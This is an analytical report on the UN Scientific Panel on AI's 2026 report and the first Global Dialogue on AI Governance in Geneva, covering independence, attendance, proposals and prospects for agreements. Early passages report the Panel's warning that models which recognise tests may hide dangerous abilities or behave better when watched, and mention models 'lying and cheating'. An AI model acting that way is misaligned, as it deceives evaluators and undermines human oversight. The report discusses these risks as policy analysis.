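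The Panel's data on capabilities, which end in spring 2026, show very fast progress. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also heard that AI generates 75% of developers' new code. Infobae reported in October that the share at Anthropic was above 90% in September.

Some forecasters expect that when AI writes much of the code for new AI, a feedback loop will speed up progress further. The Panel warns that this would also make people more likely to lose control of systems that might eventually outsmart them.

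Testing has also become harder. According to the Panel, a model that recognises a test could hide dangerous abilities during it, on a person's instructions or of its own accord. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### Is the Panel independent?

Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" when he presented its report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden replied that the report does not establish this (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026). They treat independence from companies and independence from states as separate questions. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain paid for the Panel's work, along with the Omidyar Network Fund,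 whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The Panel's report names these funders but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. The researchers emphasise that none of this proves improper influence.

When governments negotiated the resolution, they argued about how independent the Panel should be from them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and richer countries fiercely opposed it. Protecting the Panel from large technology companies was much less controversial.

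The report answers part of the criticism. As UN "experts on mission", the members promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules govern their conduct. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content. But these rules deal with instructions, and a member who receives none could still own shares in an AI company or depend on its research grants. Tucker and colleagues are right that the public should be able to check for such interests. Of the three models they name, they prefer that of the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel has a committee review them in confidence.

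They also object to how the Panel presents agreement. They quote its report as noting that "no member endorses every point", but the report says that no member "is expected to" do so, an ordinary disclaimer that leaves open whether anyone disagreed. The objection is still valid, because the Panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements and readers cannot tell where its 40 members differed. The report is better at showing where other researchers disagree. The economic forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply.

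Another objection is that the Panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues cite the doubling time, which is a weaker example than the cybersecurity findings because METR is not a developer. The Panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security, draws on the company's own report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides some outside support. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

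Tucker and colleagues think the Panel's report gives too much prominence to frontier models and catastrophic risk, which prominent members of the Panel study, and too little to the harms of existing systems. Aneja and Gupta have nearly the opposite complaint about the Dialogue, whose agenda put opportunities and capacity before safety and human rights. Both criticisms can be right, because the Panel did not set the Dialogue's agenda. Most of the report's seven domains concern everyday uses of AI, but the Panel does not explain how it chose its topics or decided which to emphasise, so the space it gives to a risk is not a reliable measure of how serious that risk is.

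Other critics focused on responsibility and power. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, agrees with the Panel that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, but thinks the rest of the report obscures who made those decisions. The report does describe models as "lying and cheating", which can distract readers from the companies that trained them. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's own plans would strengthen the concentration of power that worries the Panel. This is a real danger for capacity-building if the money mainly buys services from the same few companies.

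Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its method and the records of its deliberations, and to present competing views with a stated level of confidence. They also ask for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear separation between the Panel and its secretariat. Amandeep Gill, who leads the UN's technology office, coordinates that secretariat. At the launch, he said the realities in the report were now "independently verified" (UN News, 2026). This is too strong, because the Panel reviewed other people's research without repeating it. Gill was also praising work his own office had supported. The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

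The Panel makes no recommendations, so it does not say whether safety or capacity-building should come first. Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports Bengio's explanation that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. The resolution would not have allowed recommendations, but Bengio's reason is still a good one, since a government that dislikes a recommendation can use it as an excuse to reject the evidence. However, the Panel's report sometimes comes close to giving advice, as when it calls a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent" change in its field without comparing it with other changes.

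### When a regulator cannot test what it must approve

A country often needs capacity to make AI safe. Tigrinya has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Panel cites a study in which machine translation to or from Tigrinya turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". If a regulator had to decide whether to approve a medical chatbot in Tigrinya, the developer's excellent results in English would be of little help.

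The regulator could begin with 50 typical questions and ask a doctor who speaks Tigrinya to check the answers. Finding no dangerous answers would be reassuring but not conclusive. As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases contain no errors, the true error rate may still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 6% for 50 questions, or about one dangerous answer in 17, and 1% for 300 questions. At ten minutes per answer, the larger test would take the doctor 50 hours, which is a small investment in local skills for a large gain in safety.

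In Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked for investment in multilingual evaluations, local benchmarks, independent audits and regional testing centres, led by institutions and civil society groups from developing countries. These organisations would test AI systems before anyone uses them in health, welfare, education, migration or policing. Donors could count such a programme as either safety or capacity-building.

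Adding more doctors and questions to an evaluation will not help if the model behaves differently during tests. One promising method is to read the model's internal activity for signs of deception, but outside evaluators need much deeper access to closed models than developers usually give them. A small country can train excellent evaluators and still have no way to make a company in California give them that access. In such cases, capacity will not help without better safety methods and rules that require access.

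Capacity-building can also fail when the tools are badly designed. In a 2025 experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice results by 48%. A version with safeguards, which gave hints and guided students step by step, improved them by 127%. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the safeguards reduced this harm. A ministry that measured only access to AI or practice results would have judged the ordinary chatbot a success.

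### Where the two priorities conflict

With open-weight models, governments cannot fully achieve both safety and capacity-building. A country can keep sensitive data at home and adapt such a model to its languages, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Countries can lose access to other models. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can neither see the misuse nor stop it. The United Nations report describes this gap but does not specify how much risk a country should accept in return for independence.

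Restricting access to a model keeps it from many defenders as well as attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because attackers could also use it to find security flaws. This was a sensible precaution, but it left most countries without a tool that could have helped them protect their hospitals and power grids. The protection is also temporary, since freely available models reach similar abilities about half a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The delay makes countries safer only if they have people who can repair their systems in the meantime.

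Safety and capacity-building compete most directly for money and attention. A government with 50 AI specialists can do little about controlling highly autonomous systems, but it can train procurement officers and test products in its own languages, so it can reasonably put capacity-building first. The United States, China and the leading companies have the models and most of the expertise, so they should put safety first. If the Dialogue adopted the governments' ranking for everyone, it could give those with the most power over the technology an excuse to neglect its most serious risks. AI Safety Asia's proposed workstream on catastrophic risk would reduce that danger, provided the leading developers' home countries took part.

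## What the Geneva meeting produced, measured against what was asked

The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, both came to Geneva, but at least 30 other UN members did not. Guterres told the opening ceremony that "193 nations are stepping through" an open door together, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Tanner and colleagues also wrote that all 193 member states sat at the same table. The UN later counted 163 delegations, though every member had the right to attend. Some of the absent governments may have followed the meeting online or relied on a bloc such as the Group of 77 to speak for them.

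### Who came

Several different attendance figures are in circulation. Most of them come from Rein Tammsaar, who gave a new one on each of three days.

| Source | People | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, opening, 6 July | Nearly 4,000 stakeholders | Not given |
| Tammsaar, closing, 7 July | More than 4,200 registered | Nearly 170 states, 1,800 entities |
| Tammsaar, 8 July | 2,200 participated | Not given |
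| United Nations, after the meeting | More than 3,000 participants | 163 countries, more than 1,000 stakeholder entities |

The United Nations transcript of the closing session shows that 4,200 was the number of registrations. If a little over 3,000 people came, about seven in ten registrants attended, which is plausible given that many would have needed a visa and an expensive flight. The figure of 2,200 is harder to explain. It may have been a provisional count or have left out some group of participants.

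The registration figures have still spread widely. Legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! wrote in October that the meeting brought together more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, citing the UN's FAQ. The FAQ now gives the lower figures, so the UN presumably corrected it. The Geneva office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which helped fund travel, reports around 4,000 stakeholders from more than 170 countries. The best figures are the later ones, more than 3,000 people and 163 countries, which also appear in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

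Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended, so probably more than half of the delegations had neither a leader nor a minister. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, complained that some major frontier developers were missing. Several of their executives belong to the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body of about 44 members, including heads of state, according to Tanner and colleagues. It first met on 8 July and has members from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. But the commission is part of ITU's summit, not of the Dialogue.

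Those who did attend had little time to speak. Jovan Kurbalija, who co-led the session on AI divides, counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words in three hours. Speakers averaged 281 words, or about two minutes, which let them state a position but left hardly any time to reply to each other.

### What Guterres proposed

Guterres named four priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. He built much of his case for safety on children. Companies test every toy, he said, but AI reached children before anyone had asked what it would do to them. He called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach:

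- No company should deploy it without safety tests designed for children and independent oversight.
- AI must never produce sexual images of children, and companies have to find, report and delete any that appear.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human support.

Taken literally, "any system a child can reach" covers almost every public chatbot. The rule on sexual images is already part of criminal law in many countries. The other two depend on people whom companies cannot easily supply, such as independent reviewers who understand child development and helpline staff who speak the child's language. In a country without a helpline, the chatbot has nobody to connect the child to.

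The UN's Geneva newsroom reported that Guterres wanted "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries, and Tanner and colleagues repeated the phrase, but it overstates what he proposed in his speech. He proposed a network of centres that would share knowledge and training, and a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He did not propose any protection against a loss of access like the one in June, when an American order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

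On transparency, Guterres repeated his proposal from two weeks earlier for an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which calls on every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems and to power all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030. He warned that by then data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries. He also demanded a ban on lethal autonomous weapons under international law, while acknowledging that the Dialogue deals only with civilian AI.

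### Which proposals gained backing

The Dialogue could not formally adopt any of this. The capacity network has the most official support of the proposals, and more than 20 governments had already nominated centres for it. In the closing plenary, one of its co-facilitators, from a digital university in Senegal, said that the centres had agreed on common principles, governance arrangements and priorities within a few months, and that the network was about to start operating. He stressed that it connects existing centres and does not create another institution. Governments probably accepted it so easily because they could join by naming a university they already had.

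The other proposals had less backing. Guterres said he would shortly submit recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly, which has discussed versions of the idea since 2024. In its account of the results, the UN says he "pressed for" the fund and the environmental initiative. That wording is accurate, since both still need money or consent from others. Guterres said that only "a few companies" had taken first steps on their environmental footprint. The UN lists the child safety pledge among the initiatives announced in Geneva but names no company that has signed it.

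The pledge's aim has political support. In June the G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to the user's age and for coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. Speakers from many countries returned to children's safety in Geneva, and the Co-Chairs later gave it a prominent place in their summary. This support is a good basis for national laws, but wanting to protect children does not commit a government to Guterres's three rules.

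The UN also counts more than 350 entries in its online Partnerships Hub as part of the first Dialogue. That count overstates what the meeting produced, because it combines commitments with announcements and initiatives, some of which would have existed without the meeting. One example of practical work is an open chatbot from Current AI, a public-private partnership. Its chief executive told the closing plenary that it would release the first version two days later, with a model from Switzerland, computing power from Finland, data from India and safeguards from an American non-profit.

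### The Co-Chairs' summary

Egriselda López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, nine weeks after the meeting. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they observed four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh the opportunities against the risks and that countries build capacity instead of only gaining access.
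- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harm, need consideration throughout the life cycle of AI.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The UN offers a distinctive platform for cooperation and for making existing initiatives more coherent.

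Three of these areas closely match the thematic clusters on opportunities, divides and human rights. The remaining cluster, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, has no area of its own. Its second subject, interoperability, appears in the fourth area, but none of the four mentions testing models, limits on dangerous capabilities or reports of incidents. Most groups other than governments had put safety first in the written consultation. Tammsaar himself had said in his closing speech that the safety discussion was about "a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards".

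The Co-Chairs were listing points on which they had heard agreement, and they may have left out safety because governments agreed less about it than about children or investment. The omission looked awkward within days, however. In the same month, the chief executives of several leading AI companies publicly called for slower development, and the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, warned G20 finance ministers about AI.

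The summary also shows how a remark in a session could reach the written result. Rashid Khan, the co-lead from the company Yellow.ai, told the closing plenary that access to AI does not create prosperity or jobs by itself, but capacity does. Two months later, almost the same idea appeared in the summary's first area of convergence. The co-leads evidently had some influence, though it helped that few people in the room opposed this point.

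The Co-Chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). In the closing plenary, Austria's state secretary said the two days of discussion had strengthened his conviction that the world needs a binding framework, because "good intentions do not stop harm". The United States had argued the same afternoon for voluntary cooperation with companies. Russia's deputy minister said that model developers, cloud providers and chip producers sometimes restrict access to their technology.

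According to CADE, the summary points towards a next round that helps developing countries shape and govern AI as well as use it, and records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. In Geneva, Tammsaar had wanted participants to arrive at the second Dialogue in May 2027 "not with restated principles, but with named, supported, and result-oriented commitments", and by that standard the four areas are still principles.

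### What weight an unnegotiated summary carries

In its FAQ, the United Nations calls the four areas the Co-Chairs' own observations and "not a negotiated outcome document". No government approved the text, so none is bound by it. Its main practical effect is that resolution 79/325 requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to take the earlier summary into account. A diplomat who wants capacity-building on the next agenda can cite it, but others can object that it records only the views of two ambassadors.

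The UN says it left out negotiation deliberately so that every country could take part on an equal footing. This argument has some merit, because when countries negotiate over individual words, a large foreign ministry can send a lawyer to every session while a small mission has to choose which ones to attend. But because no country had to accept the text, readers can't tell from it how many countries support each point.

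The Co-Chairs present human rights as an area of convergence, whereas the scholars at EJIL: Talk! concluded from the national statements that governments are divided over the need for a human rights-based approach. Both can be right because the Co-Chairs' wording is weak. A government can agree that human rights deserve consideration and still reject human rights law as the basis of its AI policy. If governments had negotiated the wording, those that wanted a stronger version would have had to argue for it openly, and the public would know who refused, but they might also have failed to agree on any wording.

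### The June demands

By the end of June 2026, AI Safety Asia had published its list of what the first session should produce, Balaraman Ravindran had called for agreed minimum rules, and civil society groups had asked for a basis in human rights law. The table compares these requests with the results up to early December.

| Demand | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few workstreams in order of priority | Not met | Four clusters covered all seven subjects; four areas of convergence, without a ranking |
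| Named stewards from several regions | Not met | Eight co-leads for the Geneva sessions, none for work afterwards |
| A reporting cycle | Partly met | The Scientific Panel and UN agencies report to the Dialogue; governments do not |
| A route for stakeholders' evidence | Partly met | 1,532 submissions and remarks in the sessions; no duty to explain how the Co-Chairs used them |
| A place for catastrophic risk | Not met | Speakers raised it; no workstream and no area of convergence |
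| A human rights basis | Partly met | An area of convergence, but only as something to consider |
| Steps towards agreements | Partly met | Common ground on broad points; no shared test, standard or form |

None of the seven demands was fully met, but the comparison is a little unfair to the Co-Chairs. AI Safety Asia published its list a week before the meeting, when the programme had been final for some time, and the Dialogue cannot take decisions. The Co-Chairs could still have proposed workstreams in their summary without anyone's permission. In November, the Center on International Cooperation said the new Co-Chairs had yet to choose the themes for the second Dialogue.

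The co-leads came closest to the stewards AI Safety Asia had in mind, but their role lasted only one session. Two of the four ministers did not present the results. Spain's minister had already left, and Linda Bonyo told the closing plenary that he had gone home to celebrate a football victory. A minister from Senegal replaced the minister from Trinidad and Tobago and reported on AI divides with Kurbalija. The co-leads on safety, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica and Rebecca Finlay, continued after the meeting. On 21 September they published recommendations for the UN in a business magazine, but as commentators with no mandate to pursue them.

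*Reporting.* ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, told delegates that governments had asked UN agencies, in a separate General Assembly resolution on the information society, to map their AI capacity-building programmes, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. In the first results, the agencies listed 623 initiatives, of which only 87, or one in seven, involved more than one UN body. The agencies offered many tools and research papers but comparatively little training, and they seldom reported what their programmes had achieved. AI Safety Asia wanted this kind of regular check, but on governments rather than the UN.

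The UN's FAQ sets a demanding standard by defining inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute "and to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". The five civil society coalitions' joint report tests that standard, because the Global Network Initiative posted it on 31 July, more than five weeks before the Co-Chairs' summary came out. According to CADE, the coalitions asked the Co-Chairs to write their proposed bans into the summary. They also wanted the report on capacity-building to reaffirm the UN human rights office's role in tying the Dialogue to human rights standards. The four areas of convergence contain no ban and do not mention the office.

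The Co-Chairs could reasonably reply that they could not report convergence on any ban because governments had not converged on one. But they should have said whether they rejected the coalitions' proposals, found too little support for them or ran out of time.

*Catastrophic risk.* Guterres asked for common baselines and evaluation methods for frontier systems, and warned that some lines "cannot be uncrossed". Romania's delegate called for restraint where AI's destructive potential is greatest and welcomed talks between the leading AI powers. Speakers raised the subject, but nobody left Geneva with the task of following it up. In September, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) were still asking the UN to develop a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct and the commitments that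 frontier developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

*Steps towards agreements.* Bogantes Zamora told the closing plenary that effective governance does not require every country to follow the same model. She listed practical ways to connect different models: common definitions, shared evaluation methods, incident reports and cross-border "sandboxes", in which companies test products under regulators' supervision. Any of these would help the countries Ravindran described, which have no developers of their own. The Dialogue has not yet produced any of them. The resolution already required the steps that did follow, a date in New York and two new Co-Chairs.

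### How observers judged the meeting

Most observers thought the first Dialogue was a useful start but produced little, and they disagreed mainly about how much to expect from a first meeting. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six outcomes to be spread over the first two Dialogues, and recommended using the first to structure the agenda, test assumptions and build confidence. The Geneva meeting produced none of the six outcomes but did most of that preparatory work.

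In the Center on International Cooperation's later assessment, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij credits the first cycle with setting up a universal process, testing the format and finding areas of broad convergence. He sees the universality that makes the forum legitimate as its main difficulty too, because getting beyond the lowest common denominator becomes harder as more countries take part. The four areas of convergence support his point, since few governments, if any, would object to protecting children or investing in skills.

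Bogantes Zamora and Finlay called Geneva "an important first step" that had provided a roadmap, but the gaps they listed make that roadmap look incomplete. They saw no structured way for the Panel's scientists and the diplomats to talk to each other, and no dedicated fund to help poorer participants attend, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. At the closing plenary, Finlay passed on a suggestion to address the first gap by aligning the Panel's seven working groups with the Dialogue's four clusters. As co-leads, they had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise.

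The experts at Brookings were divided. Several called the outcome a glass half full, and more than one thought Geneva had given Global South governments their first real opportunity to influence AI governance. They also credited the Panel's report with widening the UN's focus from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract. Some said the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more. That reading is too pessimistic, because the resolution sets no end date.

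The sharpest criticism came from Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, which Tech Policy Press published a week after the meeting. He argued that governments agree that AI needs governance but not what the governance is for. The people who built the internet disagreed about privacy and censorship, but they shared the aim of letting every network connect to every other. In his view, AI governance has no such shared aim, so countries merely balance competing interests. He blamed the United States and China in particular for attending without committing to anything.

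The comparison with the internet is only partly convincing. Governments set safety standards for aircraft and medicines by agreeing only on which accidents to prevent, without first settling what flying or medicine is for. Countries could start the same way on AI, with a shared list of failures to report, while they continue to argue about growth and sovereignty. But Komaitis is right that nobody in Geneva settled even the smaller question of which failures to prevent.

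He also accused the UN of confusing consultation with collaboration, because governments made the decisions and treated companies, engineers and civil society as guests. Much of this was deliberate under the resolution, and giving mixed groups real authority would raise the question of why unelected companies should share it. Still, the record supports him on the main point, because stakeholders could make submissions, speak and send emails, but the Co-Chairs alone decided what to report. He also complained that developing countries' concerns about infrastructure and computing power remained separate from the main debate. That complaint is weaker now, since the Co-Chairs later made those concerns one of their four areas of convergence.

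Komaitis nevertheless called the meeting "far from a failure", since such a gathering would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. Tammsaar had hoped for more, and said twice in two days that the Dialogue might become a "San Francisco moment" for AI, a reference to the conference that founded the United Nations in 1945. Delegates from 50 countries spent two months in San Francisco negotiating a binding charter, while those in Geneva met for two days and had no text to negotiate.

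## Whether a forum without binding powers can lead to agreements

The organisers of the Geneva meeting wanted delegates to discuss how to set rules for AI and did not intend to produce a treaty, the Bahraini news site GDN Online reported. Supporters of the Dialogue think such talks prepare the way for rules. Finlay expected the Dialogue to turn the Scientific Panel's evidence into direction for policymakers and to connect research efforts that had so far been isolated. Officials who have argued over the same evidence for two years should then find it easier to agree on a safety test than officials who have never met.

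Sceptics expect the text to have less substance the more governments have to approve it. The news agency AFP called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Both sides accept that the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, but they disagree about whether governments will move closer together by talking or only learn which words to avoid.

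### Why a text for everyone is usually weak

At the UN, consensus means that no government objects strongly enough to demand a vote, so an agreed text can go only as far as the most reluctant government will accept. Suppose a draft calls on developers to report serious AI incidents within three days. Many governments like this, some would prefer a month, and one wants no deadline. They could all accept "in a timely manner", but developers then wouldn't know how soon they are expected to report.

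Unanimous agreement is also harder in a larger group, even when every government is reasonable. If each government has a 1% chance of finding a particular clause unacceptable, independently of the others, a group of seven, like the G7, has a 93% chance of accepting it (0.99⁷). For 193 governments, the chance is 14% (0.99¹⁹³). With ten such clauses, the group of seven has about a 50% chance of accepting them all, while the 193 have practically none.

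In practice, many governments negotiate in blocs at the UN, so their decisions are not independent. If all 193 spoke through 20 groups, each with the same 1% chance of objecting, a single clause would have an 82% chance of passing. But each bloc must first agree internally, and much of the weakening happens at that stage. The Group of 77 and China left human rights out of its Geneva statement, although some of its members raised the subject on their own.

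The Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits is that all countries take part on formally equal terms. In November, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That cannot be literally true, because nearly 120 countries had attended the New Delhi summit in February, which leaves fewer than 80 UN members that had not. He probably meant discussions in the smaller forums.

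Consensus is customary but not legally required. The General Assembly voted on the members of the Scientific Panel, and it could also vote on a text calling for incident reports within three days. Since such resolutions do not bind states, the United States could vote against it and ignore it. The text would be stronger than one adopted by consensus, but it would lack the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based. That may be acceptable for a programme to train regulators, which can work without American support, but hardly for limits on frontier models.

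### Twenty years of the Internet Governance Forum

The closest precedent for the Dialogue is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which also began as a compromise over American power. At the 2005 UN summit on the information society in Tunis, many governments wanted an intergovernmental body to supervise the domain name system, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. The United States oversaw this system through a contract with ICANN, a non-profit in California, and had announced that summer that it would keep its role. Governments settled on a yearly forum open to everyone. In the summit's final document, the Tunis Agenda, they described it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

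The Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has never adopted a binding rule. Its supporters credit it with spreading practical knowledge, for example about internet exchange points, which let networks in the same country swap traffic without sending it abroad. It has also inspired more than 150 national, regional and youth forums. These benefits are especially important for countries with few specialists.

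Governments that wanted to agree on more had to go elsewhere. Two UN working groups on how governments should cooperate on internet policy ended in 2014 and 2018 without agreeing on recommendations. The General Assembly did adopt a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, without a vote, but it came from a committee that governments had set up to write a treaty.

The dispute over domain names also ended outside the IGF. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, the United States announced that it would give up its role, on the condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took over. The contract ended in October 2016. Many of the engineers, companies and civil society groups that designed the new arrangement knew each other from years of meetings at the IGF and elsewhere, which probably helped. But the United States decided when to give up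 its role and on what terms.

This record favours the sceptics on binding rules. It is not a complete test of their view, because nobody had asked governments to agree on anything at the IGF. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, however, are to seek common understandings under resolution 79/325. The General Assembly extended the IGF by five years, then by ten, and made it permanent in December 2025. Its long life proves little either way, because a forum that costs little and threatens no one can last whether or not it leads to rules.

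### What governments brought to Chicago in 1944

Like Finlay, Guterres prefers to compare AI with aviation. On 24 November he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Aviation shows that binding international standards are possible, but it is weaker evidence that an open discussion leads to them, because the Chicago conference was a treaty negotiation from its first day. The United States invited the delegations, and 52 countries signed the convention on 7 December 1944, after five weeks. They could draw on a 1919 convention and a quarter-century of technical rules made under it.

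At the Chicago conference, governments had conflicting commercial interests. The United States owned most of the world's long-range transport planes and wanted its airlines to fly as freely as possible. Britain, whose factories had concentrated on warplanes, wanted an international authority to share out routes and flights. The conference failed to settle the disagreement. Countries then made separate deals with each other, beginning with an agreement between the United States and Britain in Bermuda in 1946.

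They agreed much more easily on technical matters. A pilot approaching a foreign airport needs to understand the signals and instructions there, and no country gains from using different ones. Economists call this a coordination problem. Once enough others follow a standard, each country does best by following it too, so the standard needs little enforcement.

The convention also gave small countries some power. It confirmed that each state controls the airspace above its territory, so an American airline needed permission from every country where its planes had to refuel. States must accept each other's certificates of airworthiness unless the certificates fall below the common minimum standards, so a government that ignores the standards risks having its planes turned away.

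The International Civil Aviation Organization can also adopt standards without consensus. Its council, originally 21 states, adopts them by a two-thirds majority, and they take effect unless most member states register their disapproval. The council adopted the first standards in 1948. If every member had to approve each change, a single state could hold up the rules for everyone.

The Dialogue has none of these advantages. AI models reach users through cables, so developers don't depend on places such as Saint Kitts the way airlines did for refuelling. A government can block a service or refuse to buy it, but this gives it little influence over the developer if its market is small. The leading power called the 1944 conference but now opposes even a search for common understandings among governments.

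Still, the split between what succeeded and what failed in Chicago is a useful guide for AI. Shared definitions, test formats and incident reports are mostly coordination problems, since companies and regulators both save work when countries use the same form. A non-binding forum can help governments choose one. Limits on the most capable models are different, because a developer or country that ignored them might gain an advantage over those that complied. The internet followed the same pattern. Engineers have agreed on thousands of technical standards in voluntary bodies, while control of domain names, where one country's gain was another's loss, was disputed for more than a decade.

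### The route to the 2027 review

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue: Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea. The Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations. Saint Kitts and Nevis has fewer than 50,000 inhabitants, so Williams represents the kind of country the smaller forums leave out. South Korea has a national AI law and hosted one of the international AI summits, in 2024.

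Williams and Cha have six and a half months before the New York meeting, less than the eight months or so that their predecessors, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, had to prepare the Geneva one. Williams and Cha also have a harder task, because they must try to get governments to agree, while López and Tammsaar wrote a summary that nobody else had to approve.

| Date | Event | Consequence for the Dialogue |
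|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Guterres's term ends | It loses its most prominent supporter |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue in New York | The Scientific Panel presents its first full report |
| Early July 2027 | Co-Chairs' summary, if it takes as long as in 2026 | Governments get the last planned input for the common understandings |
| September 2027 | The Assembly's 82nd session opens | Earliest date for the review of the Global Digital Compact |
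| 23 November 2027 | Guterres's proposed deadline for a framework on AI risks | It falls within the 82nd session |
| September 2028 | The 82nd session ends | Latest date for the review |

The resolution does not specify whether the consultations on common understandings should take place before or after the New York meeting. The Co-Chairs must take into account "the summaries of the previous Dialogues". The plural makes most sense if it includes the second summary, in which case the consultations would have to continue into the summer. If that summary again takes nine weeks, governments will have about two months between its publication and September. It would be sensible to circulate a draft before May, let stakeholders comment on it in New York and settle the wording afterwards.

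In November the Center on International Cooperation said most of the preparation was still undecided, including the roadmap, the themes and how the Co-Chairs would run the consultations. It wants the Co-Chairs to use the Scientific Panel's work as a guide. This could make vague wording less likely, because governments find it harder to reject a finding than a slogan. In a short brief on capacity-building published on 22 November, the Panel argues that countries should test AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fail. Further briefs will cover child safety, the environment and how well different governance instruments work, according to Tanner and colleagues.

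Child safety is a promising subject for a first common understanding. The Center on International Cooperation identifies it as the theme that stood out in the Co-Chairs' summary, and no government wants to be seen opposing it. The risk is that governments will agree only that children deserve protection. It might be more useful for them to commit to recording AI-generated abuse images in the same categories, so that police and regulators can compare cases across borders. This would need no new institution, and every country could check whether the others had kept the commitment.

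The high-level review of the Compact will take place after the New York session in May 2027. The UN General Assembly placed the review in its 82nd session, and May 2027 falls in the 81st, so the background briefing by Tanner and colleagues is wrong to describe the New York session as "coinciding with the high-level review". The Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027 as the date, and the Global Network Initiative expects the review at the end of that year. Both dates are compatible with the resolution, which does not fix a month. Governments will therefore have at least four months between the New York session and the review.

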